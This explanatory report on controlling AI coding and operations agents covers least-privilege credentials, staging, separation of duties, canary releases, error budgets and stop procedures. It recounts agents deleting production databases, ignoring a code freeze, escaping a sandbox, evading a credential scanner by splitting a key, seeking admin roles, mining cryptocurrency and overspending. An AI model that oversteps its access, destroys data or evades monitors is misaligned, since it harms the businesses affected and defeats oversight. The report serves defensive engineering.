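Code review covers only changes that go through a pull request. An agent with the right credential can change a live system directly, and people may find out only when something breaks. This happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings and payments for car rental firms.

### How PocketOS lost its database

The founder, Jer Crane, gave the most detailed account a little over 30 hours after the deletion, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page dates the deletion to 24 April. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in the coding tool Cursor, was doing a routine task in staging.

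1. The agent ran into a credential that did not match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a storage disk that PocketOS rented from the hosting company Railway.
2. It searched for a key and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane's company had created this key to add and remove web addresses for its services.
3. It sent Railway a single command to delete the volume. The key was valid, so Railway's system obeyed immediately, without asking for confirmation.
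4. The volume held the production database and its backups, which disappeared too. PocketOS's latest copy elsewhere was three months old.

The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had a record of them. Crane restored the old copy and spent the day helping those firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

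*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, gives the same sequence of events but differs on two points. Crane wrote that every Railway key gives full access. Abdelwahab says that narrower keys existed, but admits that Railway's process for creating keys did not make the choice obvious. Crane also believed that the recent backups were gone. Abdelwahab says that they only looked unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. Cursor's account is missing because the company had made no public statement when The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* appeared.

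PocketOS probably recovered all its data. The Deep Dive reports that Railway's chief executive restored the data on Sunday evening, within an hour of stepping in, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* also reports the recovery. Abdelwahab says the customer has all of it, but that claim comes from Railway, which has an interest in saying so. The Deep Dive also reports that a three-month gap remains, but this matches what Crane described before the recovery and may be out of date.

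### Five controls that would have helped

A *narrow, short-lived credential* would have stopped the agent when it found the key. The blog post *Blast Radius Is the Permission Model* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes an issuing service that creates a key when a task starts. The key allows only what the task requires and expires within minutes, so an old key in a forgotten file is useless and an attacker who takes control of the agent gets very little.

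It also matters whether a key is limited in what it can reach or in what it can do. Abdelwahab describes ordinary Railway keys that cover one team's workspace, one project, or one environment within a project, but none that allow only one kind of action. A key limited to PocketOS's production environment might therefore still have been able to delete the database. Crane needed a key that could only edit web addresses.

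*Separating staging from production* means that no credential for the trial system works on the live one. PocketOS had a staging environment, but the key worked in both. When Crane asked the agent to explain, it said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. An agent's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but with proper separation, such a guess would not have harmed the live system. A company can test the separation by checking that its staging credentials fail on production.

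Crane also wants a confirmation the agent cannot give itself. He suggests typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message or email. Typing the name is a poor choice, because an agent that can look up a volume can also type its name. A code sent to somebody's phone is better, if the agent cannot read the messages and the person can see what entering the code will delete.

With *delayed deletion*, the system hides the data and erases it only after a waiting period, during which anyone with permission can undo the deletion. Railway's dashboard waited 48 hours, but the older route that the agent used did not. Railway has since added the delay to that route and to the deletion of backups. With the delay in place, the agent would still have taken PocketOS offline, but probably for minutes instead of two days. The delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time and the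 agent cannot skip the wait.

*Independent backups* are copies kept in a different place, under a credential that no agent holds. Railway's disaster backups and PocketOS's own outside copy both met this definition, but PocketOS's copy was far too old. Nightly backups limit a company's loss to about a day's bookings. Somebody should also practise restoring one, because Crane waited more than 30 hours without learning whether recovery was possible.

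A company that can add only one of these controls right away should probably start with backups. They limit the loss whether an agent, a person or a broken disk causes it, though they don't prevent deletions.

### Why a written instruction is not a boundary

PocketOS had given its agent safety rules, and Cursor's standing instructions contained more. The rule that the agent quoted afterwards forbade destructive commands in *git*, a tool for managing versions of code, unless the user asked for them. It did not mention storage disks. A person would have understood that the rule applied even more strongly to a database. But a written rule works only if the model recognises that it applies and follows it, whereas withholding a permission works even if the model does neither.

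An agent can also break a rule it has acknowledged. In July 2025, a customer of Replit, whose agent builds software from users' descriptions, declared a freeze on all changes. According to Hyrax (2026), a company that sells automated code repair, the agent acknowledged the freeze and then ran a destructive command that wiped a production database.

In a third case, the agent does not seem to have broken any instruction. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) concerns a developer who let Claude Opus 5 work directly on the live database of a personal website in July 2026. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, a Russian news story based on the developer's Reddit post, that the agent ran a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. The command needs a scratch copy, called a "shadow" database, which it empties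 first, and the agent gave it the address of the live database.

The tool reset all 22 tables, which held users, reviews and nearly 130 product entries. The agent then stopped, checked the damage and told the developer that it was at fault. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

A rule such as "never delete live data" might not have helped, because the agent probably did not think of a comparison as a deletion. The developer also said that weaker models had never wiped the database. Those models may have had the same access but never run that command, so their record was little evidence that the access was safe.

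Prisma made the database tool. Writing for the company in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) argues that such accidents are failures of tools more than of agents. Older tools print a warning and then name the option that overrides it, and an agent trying to finish its task will use that option. In one case he cites, a request to change a single field ended with 87 deleted tables. Prisma's new version has no reset command, needs no shadow database, and applies a change only if the database is in the state the change was planned for.

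Madden is promoting a product, but removing a dangerous command is clearly better than adding another warning. He concedes that no tool can stop a program that has production credentials from connecting directly. Taking away those credentials would have prevented the July reset, whichever tool the agent used.

Instructions probably make an agent attempt fewer harmful actions, but an organisation should still assume that the agent will eventually do anything its credentials allow.

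### What an agent needs at each stage

The hotel company could start with these permissions, using a separate credential for each row:

| Stage | Read | Propose | Merge | Deploy | Change settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | The project's code and made-up guest data | Code changes | No | No | No |
| Reviewing code | The proposed change and related code | Comments and corrections | No | No | No |
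| Building and testing | Code and test logs | Repairs to failed builds | No | To a disposable copy | No |
| Staging | Staging logs and error rates | Fixes | No | To staging | No |
| Releasing to production | Staging results and live error rates | A release | No | A release that a person has approved, or a rollback | No |
| Running the live system | Live logs without guests' personal data | Fixes and changes of capacity | No | Restarts and rollbacks under a tested procedure | No |
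| Maintaining the pipeline | The pipeline's rules | Changes to the rules | No | No | No, a named person applies them |

The agent never needs merge permission, even for changes that no person reviews, because the code platform can merge them once the required checks pass.

Read access can let an agent cause damage. In the PocketOS case, the agent got the power to delete the database by reading a file. Anything that contains a key, including old settings files and logs, should therefore be out of the agent's reach. This is an exception to the advice in tianpan.co's subtitle to restrict agents by what they can break instead of what they can read.

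### Protecting the pipeline's rules

Changes to the rules need separate approval partly because they affect every later release. Barnes and colleagues add a security reason, which is that an attacker could steer an agent that repairs failed builds by writing a misleading error message for it to read. If the agent can only propose a repair, the attacker may get one bad change as far as review, but if it can also edit the approval gates, the attacker may be able to get anything into production.

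The hotel can keep its release rules apart from the code, in a place the coding agents cannot write to. If the rules have to stay next to the code, the platform should require approval from a named owner of those files as well as the usual reviewer. The pipeline must also test each pull request under the existing rules. Otherwise, an agent could weaken a test requirement in a pull request and have that same request pass under the weaker requirement.

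An agent can also gain control-plane authority through a series of small extensions, which is harder to prevent. Suppose the hotel's agent starts with permission to repair failed builds. In March, the team lets it rerun flaky tests, which saves everybody time. In May, the team lets it mark a test as optional if the test keeps failing for no clear reason. In July, the team lets it raise the error rate that triggers a rollback, because the old limit caused false alarms during busy weekends. By then the agent can write a faulty change, mark the test that catches it as optional, and keep the faulty version live, even though nobody decided to let it control releases.

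The team would have seen this if it had considered the permissions in combination. Before each extension, somebody should list everything the agent can already do and work out whether adding the new permission would let it put a change into production without anyone's approval. Each extension should also have an end date, so the team has to justify keeping it.

### Separation of duties

Accountants have long used *separation of duties*, the rule that whoever makes a change does not approve it. A clerk who enters invoices, for example, should not also authorise the payments. A mistake then has to get past two people, and both would have to take part in a fraud.

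For agents, the rule has to cover the approval system as well as the code. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes a design that keeps the approval gate, the policy file, the record of actions and the auditor where the agent cannot write. The system treats an unanswered request as refused, and the record does not attribute the refusal to anyone. In the full configuration, 88.9% of harmless test cases still succeeded. The author corrected this figure from 79.6% after checking individual cases.

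According to Barnes and colleagues, the main code platforms, including GitHub and GitLab, offer agents but leave merging under human control. On GitHub, the account that opens a pull request cannot approve it, and administrators can require approval from another account before a merge. These rules work well when each account belongs to a different person.

With agents, a developer can satisfy the rule without any independent review. A developer's agent may open a pull request from its own account, and the developer may then approve it. Even if the developer reads the code carefully, nobody independent has looked at it. The same is true if a second agent under the developer's direction gives the approval. The problem is worse if an agent can use the developer's login, because it can then approve its own work in the developer's name. When GitHub launched its own coding agent in 2025, it did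 not let the person who had assigned a task approve the resulting pull request. A platform can apply the same restriction to other companies' agents only if it knows who directs them.

Duties are not separate if one person, together with all the agents that follow that person's instructions, could get a change into production, however many accounts appear in the records. Routine changes can still merge on automated checks alone, provided that somebody else controls those checks. If the developer's agents wrote both the change and the tests, the developer has effectively approved the change alone.

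A one-person company cannot separate duties, so it has to rely more on delayed deletion, backups and slow releases. It might also pay an outside specialist to approve changes to payments or logins.

### What tight limits cost

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar et al., 2026) measured how much security restrictions hinder agents. Twelve agents attempted 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of problems that agents solve by typing commands, first without restrictions and then at two levels of restriction. The first level only removed administrator rights. The stricter level also limited the agents to approved network addresses and a few writable folders.

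Every agent did worse under the strict policy, and each task cost more. The loss in success rate ranged from 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the rise in cost from 16% to 167%. Two agents show how differently this can turn out:

| Agent | Success, no restrictions | Success, no administrator rights | Success, strict policy | Cost of all 89 tasks, before and after strict policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
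| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | $46 and $123 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | $13 and $15 |

The policy made seven tasks impossible, which can account for at most 7.9 points of any agent's loss. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 18 points, so it also failed tasks it could have solved another way. The agents usually ran out of time or gave a wrong answer instead of stopping early.

These losses are probably larger than a well-prepared company would see. The researchers did not tell the agents about the restrictions, so the agents discovered each one when a command failed. The original tasks also let agents change their machines freely. For the two agents in the table, most or all of the loss came from removing administrator rights, which programs often need to install software. A company can install the necessary tools beforehand and tell the agent what it may not do. The study did not test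 whether this helps, but it takes little effort to try.

People also avoid limits that are inconvenient. PocketOS took Railway's easiest route to creating a key, which produced one with too much access. Madden says many developers give agents their production credentials because it is convenient, even though they know it is bad practice. A survey of safeguards, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), notes that stricter rules also block harmless work, and suggests rules that tighten only when the system is uncertain or suspects an attack. This keeps ordinary work fast, but it depends on the system recognising danger. Such a system might have missed the danger at PocketOS, where the agent was doing a routine task until it found the key.

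A quick, legitimate way to get more access improves safety. If an agent needs to read the live error log, the developer could request a key that reads only that log and expires after an hour. If getting that key takes three days, somebody will leave a permanent one in a file instead. There is much less reason to do so if it takes two minutes.

### Sandboxes, narrow permissions and staged writes

A *sandbox* is a restricted environment in which a program can see and use only what its owner has allowed. Teaching slides from UT Austin distinguish Claude Code's sandbox from its permission settings, which determine when the agent asks before acting. The sandbox limits what the agent's commands, and any programs they start, can touch, but users have to switch it on. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) points out that a sandbox works only if it covers every relevant effect.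 One that restricts files but leaves the network open would not have stopped the PocketOS agent from contacting Railway.

Narrow permissions take effect on the system that receives the command, so Railway could have refused the deletion wherever it came from. But permissions don't stop an agent from misusing the access it needs. An agent that has to update guests' bookings, for example, can also update them wrongly.

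*Staged writes* let an agent make changes freely, but the changes take effect only after a person or a check accepts them. *Aegis OS* (2026) gives each agent a copy of the project that shares unchanged data with the original, so creating it takes a few milliseconds. The agent can edit, build and test there without approval, using placeholders instead of real passwords. A person normally approves only once, before the agent's work moves into the real project, which removes much of the reason to bypass the limits.

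*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* tests a similar design. Its file system, YoloFS, shows what each command changed and keeps snapshots so the agent can undo changes. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked right to the agent, but the user could still reject them during a final review. But the user has to spot the damage, and may give a long list of changes no more attention than a long pull request.

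A staged file system also cannot hold back a command sent to another company's computer. *Cordon* (2026) distinguishes five points at which a safeguard can act, from before the agent plans to after its action takes effect. Once an email has gone out, only the last point remains, and the system can at most record the email or send a correction.

| Control | PocketOS deletion | July 2026 database reset | Main weakness |
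|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Stops it if the sandbox blocks Railway's address or hides the key | Stops it if the sandbox blocks the live database's address | Leaves everything inside it unprotected |
| Narrow permissions | Stop it if the key can only edit web addresses | Stop it if the agent can only read the live database | Allow harmful uses of a permission the agent needs |
| Staged file writes | Do not stop it | Do not stop it | Cover only the agent's own copy of the files |

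Both databases were on other companies' computers, so the hotel should start with narrow permissions on its live systems. It should then run its coding agents in a sandbox that can reach the code and the test database but not production. Within the sandbox, staged writes let the agents work without constantly asking for approval. Railway also offers staging for hosted systems, where a user can review a set of changes before any take effect. The PocketOS agent bypassed the protections in Railway's dashboard by sending its command through another route, so the hotel should check that its credentials don't allow the same.

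## Releasing agent changes in stages and undoing them

Narrow permissions would keep the hotel's agent away from the guest database, but the agent could still release a booking form that doesn't work. Review and tests will miss some faults, so the hotel has to find the remaining ones while they affect only a few guests, and quickly return to a working version.

### The release procedure

An agent can do most of the work in a staged release, provided that people have made certain decisions beforehand:

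| Step | What the agent may do | What people decide beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record the exact version | Save the identity of the new and old code, settings and database layout | Whether to release at all |
| 2. Release to a small share | Start the canary release once the release manager has approved it | The share of guests and how long to wait |
| 3. Compare with the old version | Collect the results for both | What to measure, and how bad a result triggers a rollback |
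| 4. Widen or roll back | Widen if every result is acceptable, or roll back at any time | The size of each stage, and which changes a rollback cannot undo |
| 5. Confirm recovery | Check the version on every machine and make a test booking | What counts as recovered |

The agent needs approval to start a release but not to roll one back, because a needless rollback usually causes only a delay. In Anthropic's insurer example, the system blocks a production release if the automatic check for the release manager's approval fails to run, but the agent can still roll back a release.

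Few organisations seem to have gone this far. Help Net Security's *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (2026) reports on a survey by JetBrains, which sells software for running pipelines. In the survey, about 49% of organisations used AI for some task related to their pipelines, but only 8% ran AI steps inside a build or test.

### What a small release can reveal

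Suppose the booking site handles a million requests an hour. A request is one message from a guest's browser, such as a search for free rooms. The hotel sends 1% of requests to the new version for 30 minutes, so the new version handles 5,000 of them. The old version fails on 0.1% of requests, so a new version with the same failure rate would produce about 5 errors.

If a fault raises the error rate to 1%, about 50 errors appear instead of 5, which is easy to see. Releasing the same fault to everyone for half an hour would have caused about 5,000 errors. But if the rate rises only to 0.12%, the canary produces 6 errors instead of 5. A version without the fault would produce 6 or more by chance about 38% of the time, so 6 errors are almost no evidence of a fault.

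The smaller fault still matters because, after a full release, it causes 200 extra errors an hour and within a day does more damage than the larger one would have done in its half hour. The hotel needs about 165,000 requests to detect it 80% of the time while raising a false alarm on 5% of good releases. Collecting them takes more than 16 hours at 1% of traffic but less than two hours at 10%. A sensible plan is to look for large faults at 1% and smaller ones at 10%.

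People have to choose the threshold for a rollback because a lower one catches more bad releases but also reverses more good ones. If the hotel rolled back at 10 errors in 5,000 requests, it would reverse about 3% of good releases and catch a doubling of the error rate only about half the time. At 15 errors, it would almost never reverse a good release but would miss more than nine in ten doublings. AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment (AgentOps)*, which covers releasing agents themselves, recommends starting with thresholds based on current performance and tightening them as the track record grows.

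A threshold copied from another system may be useless. The insurer's agent rolls back a change in staging if more than 1% of requests fail, but the hotel's old version fails on only 0.1%. With the insurer's threshold, a new version at the hotel could fail nine times as often as the old one and still pass. It is safer to compare the two versions over the same half hour, which also accounts for a busy evening or a slow card company because both versions would be affected.

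These calculations assume that errors occur independently. But one guest who keeps pressing a broken button can produce ten errors, so the hotel should also count the guests who encountered errors. A form that charges the wrong price may produce no errors, so the comparison should also include the share of guests who complete a booking and the average price they pay.

### What rollback cannot undo

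A rollback restores the old code, but whatever the faulty version did in the meantime remains:

- *Deleted data* comes back only from a backup.
- *Sent messages* stay in people's inboxes. The hotel can send a correction, which some guests will not read.
- *Payments* need a refund, which may take days to arrive.
- *Database changes* can stop the old version from working. If the new form deletes the column of late-arrival notes, the old reception screen will look for that column and fail.

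Playtech's *Inteligența artificială scrie cod în câteva minute*, a Romanian news story on AI and software stability, also warns that returning to an earlier version can cause further trouble if the update changed a database. The hotel can avoid most of this by splitting the change into two releases. The first adds the new column and keeps the old one, so a rollback still works. The second deletes the old column weeks later, when no version needs it.

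The effects of an agent's action can quickly spread too far to undo. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an internal model that OpenAI had told to post some results only to the company's internal Slack. The results were for a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The contest's instructions asked for a public pull request on GitHub, and the model followed those, after spending an hour finding a way out of its sandbox. OpenAI soon closed the pull request, but several contestants had already used the method in their entries. The disclosure did little harm, but closing the pull request would have been just as ineffective if the model had posted guests' addresses.

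A person has to approve a release's irreversible effects before it starts, as with any other irreversible action. A canary release only reduces the number of these effects. If a new booking form sends a wrong confirmation email to every guest who books, a 1% release still sends it to 1% of them.

### How a rollback made things worse at Knight Capital

Undoing the latest change can also be the wrong response. On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a faulty software release that involved no AI. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, published its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied them.

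Knight had written new code for its order router, which splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The new code reused a signal that had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the code that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and did not retest the function.

From 27 July 2012, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight, and nobody checked the work. When orders carrying the signal arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no instruction to stop. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades.

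Knight's staff tried to fix this by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. The signal kept arriving, so those servers started Power Peg too.

Releasing in stages did not help because a canary tests only what happens while it runs, and the trading programme that used the new code did not begin until 1 August. According to the SEC, a written requirement for a second person to check the servers could have prevented the event. For this reason, the hotel's procedure ends with checking the version on every machine.

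Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop new orders, and the screen that showed the account's contents did not show the limit.

### Why more releases mean more failures

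Agents make all this more urgent because they increase the number of releases. If 5% of releases fail and the hotel goes from 20 releases a week to 100, failures rise from one a week to five, even though each release is no riskier than before. If each failure takes the site down for five minutes, downtime over 30 days rises from about 21 minutes to 107.

Frequent releases also leave less time to watch each one. With 100 releases in a 40-hour week, a new one starts every 24 minutes, before the previous half-hour canary has finished. The hotel then has to run several canaries at once, combine changes or delay some of them.

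Most companies will see less than a fivefold increase. CircleCI, which runs pipelines for other companies, examined 28 million pipeline runs and found that average throughput rose by 59%, with almost all of the increase among the top teams (Powell and Schmitt, 2026, *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery*).

The failure rate may rise as well. The best-known evidence comes from DORA, Google's research programme on how teams deliver software. Its latest annual survey, reported in *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025), drew nearly 5,000 responses. People who used AI more reported that their teams delivered more changes but that their releases were less stable. RedMonk (2025) noted that the previous year's survey had also linked AI use to instability, but to lower throughput rather than higher. In *The ROI of AI-assisted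 Software Development* (2026), a later DORA guide based on the 2025 survey, instability is the second-largest of the ten effects the survey estimated, after individual effectiveness.

The survey cannot establish that AI caused the instability, because it relies on people's own reports, and it predates most of today's agents. People who used AI more also reported better code quality, so poor code is not the obvious explanation. DORA suggests that the extra code overwhelms pipelines and reviewers, and it describes the problem as a temporary effect of learning. It may be temporary, but the relationship has appeared in two successive surveys. At the company that doubled its output, by contrast, the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly.

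DORA gives an example of how AI could raise the cost of failed releases. A company makes 50 releases a year, 5% of them fail, and each failure lasts four hours at $100,000 an hour, for a total of $1 million. With AI, it makes 56 releases and 6% fail, which adds $344,000 (InfoQ, 2026). The extra releases alone account for $120,000 of the increase, and the higher failure rate accounts for the rest. All the inputs are assumptions, and a company should replace them with its own figures.

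### Using an error budget to suspend releases

An *error budget* is the amount of failure an organisation has decided to tolerate over a period. If the hotel wants its booking site to be available 99.9% of the time, its budget is 0.1% of 30 days, or 43.2 minutes of downtime. If each failure lasts five minutes, 20 releases a week would stay within that budget, but 100 would cause more than twice the downtime it allows.

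The budget gives the hotel a rule for suspending agent releases, so staff don't have to argue about it during a bad week. While more than half of the budget remains, agents follow the normal procedure. Below half, a person must approve each expansion of a release. When the budget runs out, agents may only roll back, and people release only urgent repairs until enough of the old failures are more than 30 days old. The halfway threshold is a matter of judgement, but the hotel should choose it in advance.

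Canary releases use very little of the budget. A version that fails completely for 1% of guests over half an hour uses the equivalent of 0.3 minutes of downtime, so the budget would cover 144 such failures, but only one full release that took the site down for half an hour. This is the main reason a company can release more often without becoming less reliable, as long as the canaries catch the faults.

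An error budget measures only what the hotel counts as failure, which here is downtime. An agent could post wrong prices or quietly delete old guest records without using any of it. A fault at the hosting company may use all of it. Suspending agent releases still makes sense then, because guests have already had enough trouble that month. The agents must not be able to change the target or the way the hotel measures downtime, because either would let them control their own suspension.

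### How to stop the agents

Suspending releases leaves the agents running, and sometimes the agents must be stopped too. Knight had no procedure for shutting down its router when it malfunctioned. The SEC concluded that Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

Many companies could not cut off an agent quickly. In a survey by Palo Alto Networks, a security company, organisations took 2.5 days on average to revoke or replace a compromised credential, according to Help Net Security's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (2026). Revoking a credential can also break other services that use it. 53% of engineers recorded agents' actions under their own identity or access token. If an agent works with an engineer's token, revoking it also locks out the engineer, who may be trying to repair the damage. Palo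 Alto Networks benefits from worry about this problem, but giving each agent its own credential, used for nothing else, is a simple remedy.

The hotel's procedure could have four steps:

1. Revoke the agent's credentials, including any keys it has created or found.
2. Halt its queued work. The agent may have scheduled a job for midnight, started other agents, or left an approved release waiting in the pipeline, and these may run under other credentials.
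3. Put each system into a safe state. For the booking site, this normally means one known version for every guest, with no half-finished release. If that version charges wrong prices, it means closing the form and displaying a telephone number.
4. Check that nothing is still running, and save the records before anybody restarts a machine.

This order suits an agent that is doing harm. If the agent is just producing too much work, it is better to halt the queue first and let the current step finish, because an agent that loses access halfway through a database change can leave the database in a worse state than either the old version or the new one.

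The reservations manager and whoever is on call should be able to order a stop without asking anyone. A mistaken stop delays some work, but waiting for a director to answer the phone can be very expensive. Knight, for example, was losing about $10 million a minute. Restarting can wait, so only the release manager should be able to order it. A stop can end a long series of harmful actions, but PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, before anybody could have ordered a stop.

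### How OpenAI withdrew and restored a model

OpenAI similarly paused internal access to the model that had escaped its sandbox, after that and other such incidents. In one of them, a security scanner blocked the model from using a credential to look up other systems' private solutions to a problem. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them only when it ran the program, so the scanner never detected the whole credential.

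It then built new tests from the failures and trained the model to retain its instructions over long runs. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, because steps that look acceptable individually can have an unacceptable combined result. If the monitor detects that the model may be getting around a restriction, it pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm.

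Before restoring access, OpenAI reran a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access. Several weeks later, on 20 July 2026, it reported no serious circumvention since.

The order of steps is worth copying: pause, turn the failures into tests, make the repair, rerun the original situations, and restore access for a few people first. The evidence that the repair worked is weaker, because OpenAI gives no catch rates and assessed its own system, and a model may not attempt the same thing when someone reruns a task.

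### Agents that respond to faults

An agent may also be the first to respond to faults unrelated to a release. If the customer has chosen autonomous mode, Microsoft's Azure agent may restart a service or add capacity without asking for approval. But Playtech reports that in a 2026 survey by PagerDuty, which sells software for alerting engineers, 44% of organisations required human involvement when AI repairs a fault that directly affects customers. The others do not necessarily let agents act alone, since some may not use them for such work.

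Finding the cause is the difficult part. If the booking form starts to crash after an update, the reason may be the new code, a wrong setting, too little memory or a fault at an outside company. A rollback would help if the new code were at fault. A restart would hide a memory problem for a few hours, and neither would help with a fault at the outside company. Microsoft's demonstration of a four-second rollback did not test diagnosis. An agent that always undid the latest release would have repeated the Knight technicians' mistake more quickly.

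In OpenAI's reruns, an agent twice ran into trouble on the machines it was using. In one case, a number of processes (running programs) got stuck, and the model issued a command to end every process it had permission to end. The command timed out before it took effect. In the other, the model noticed that something it had been using was gone. It logged in to its owner's other machines without a good reason and tried, unsuccessfully, to get into colleagues' machines. This was a research model doing other work, so the examples are weak evidence of how often a commercial operations agent would go wrong. But OpenAI judged both actions to be minor, and the first could have shut down the booking site if it had happened on the hotel's live servers.

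An agent that restores missing resources can work against the on-call engineer (the person whose turn it is to deal with faults). Suppose the engineer takes a faulty server out of service to examine it. The agent detects that the server is missing and restarts it, which erases the evidence. The engineer then rolls the site back to version 41, but the agent's task is to keep the approved version running, so it reinstalls version 42. If the errors stop for a while, the engineer can't tell which action was responsible, even from the agent's log.

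The engineer and the agent should not both be able to change the system at the same time. When the engineer takes over an incident, the hotel's system should automatically limit the agent to reading logs and suggesting causes, and cancel any repairs it has queued. The agent should regain its other permissions only when the engineer hands them back, along with a note of any changes it must leave alone, such as the return to version 41. Before the engineer arrives, the agent may try an approved repair once. If the fault comes back, the agent should call the engineer instead of repeating the repair, because restarting a service every hour doesn't fix whatever keeps making it fail.

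## Overseeing agents that allocate computing power and money

An agent that adds machines to speed up a slow booking site also spends money and may take machines that another team needs. How closely a person should control the agent depends on what it is allocating.

### Three kinds of allocation

*The computing an agent itself uses* includes running the model and any tests. A developer normally controls this by choosing a model and a task within a budget that a manager has set. But an agent can start ten more agents or retry a failing step all night, so the cost no longer depends on how many hours the developer works.

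An engineer normally decides which machines software runs on, and often sets an automatic scaling rule, such as adding a machine whenever the existing ones are more than 70% busy. Such a rule can only add more of the same machine, but an agent can choose larger machines or rent services that nobody had considered.

Several teams may share computing capacity, such as a pool of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. A manager usually decides how much each team gets, and a team that loses out can argue. If an agent allocates the capacity instead, it decides whether other people's work goes ahead, and its supervisor may have no authority over those people.

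### Two near misses at Anthropic

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed two relevant actions that its auto mode classifier had blocked inside the company. In one long session, Claude tried to end processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. In the other, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, but it chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Whoever received that role could have deleted machines or raised spending limits.

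These are Anthropic's own brief accounts, in an article promoting the classifier. Anthropic does not explain why Claude attempted either action, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked the accounts. The article lists only internal incidents that the classifier caught, although the classifier let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's tester experiment.

Narrow credentials that let the agent end only the jobs it had started, and did not let it assign roles, would have helped in both cases. A spending limit would not have, because it restricts what an agent can create, not what it can delete or whom it can give access to.

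### Runaway bills

In May 2026, an operator gave an agent unrestricted access to an AWS account and asked it to map DN42, a network on which hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the agent rented five machines with 48 virtual processors each, plus supporting services. People in the network estimated that a machine costing $5 a month would have been enough. The agent then ran its setup template several more times, which duplicated everything. The operator noticed about a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

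The story comes from Lan Tian (2026), in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, and has no independent confirmation. Lan Tian also describes strangers misleading the agent and wasting its outgoing data traffic, which AWS charges for, so they may have added to the bill. The agent's AWS key was due to expire the following week, too late to limit a loss that built up in a day.

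Amazon's own overspending built up much more slowly. The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed* summarises a Financial Times report on a project that used Claude to match author records to product listings. The project ran 860% over budget, and nobody noticed for five months. Two other projects overspent by about $541,000 and $134,000. Amazon replied that a few isolated examples do not reflect how its teams work.

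It is unclear whether Claude was working as an agent or just answering the same kind of question millions of times, but the control problem is similar in both cases. A misconfigured AI job may keep running and incurring charges, whereas faulty conventional code often crashes. If the $1.8 million was spread evenly over five months, spending was about $12,000 a day, and an alert for sudden increases would have had nothing to detect after the first day.

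Stolen credentials can be just as expensive. InfoQ also describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month but was charged $14,000 in one day after attackers used its stolen access keys to run Claude models. The agency's chatbot needed only one cheap model, but the keys worked for all of them. No agent caused the charge, but an agent with the same keys could have spent money as quickly.

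### What happened with ROME

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by an Alibaba-affiliated team, reports that ROME, an agent the team was training, diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. The team discovered this after Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. They first suspected a wrong setting or a break-in, but the alerts kept recurring at times that matched episodes in which the agent was running code. The agent's logs showed that it had started the commands itself. It had also opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. None of the task prompts had asked for either action.

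The matching times and logs are good evidence that the agent issued the commands. The paper gives no figure for how much computing power went to mining. It rules out prompts that asked for mining, but not the possibility that something in the public code behind the training tasks suggested it. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that neither the team nor Alibaba immediately responded to requests for comment. The diversion is therefore a credible claim by the people who ran the system, but it has not been independently established.

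A quota would not have revealed the mining, because the agent used GPUs that the team had already set aside for training. The bill might have looked normal too. An overseer therefore needs to know what the machines are doing as well as how many are running, and should block outgoing connections that the work doesn't need.

### Why alerts come too late

Suppose the hotel company's agent starts 50 powerful machines at $30 an hour each, or $1,500 an hour in total. If a spending alert arrives after 8 hours, the company has already lost $12,000. If a quota limits the agent to 5 machines, the same delay costs $1,200.

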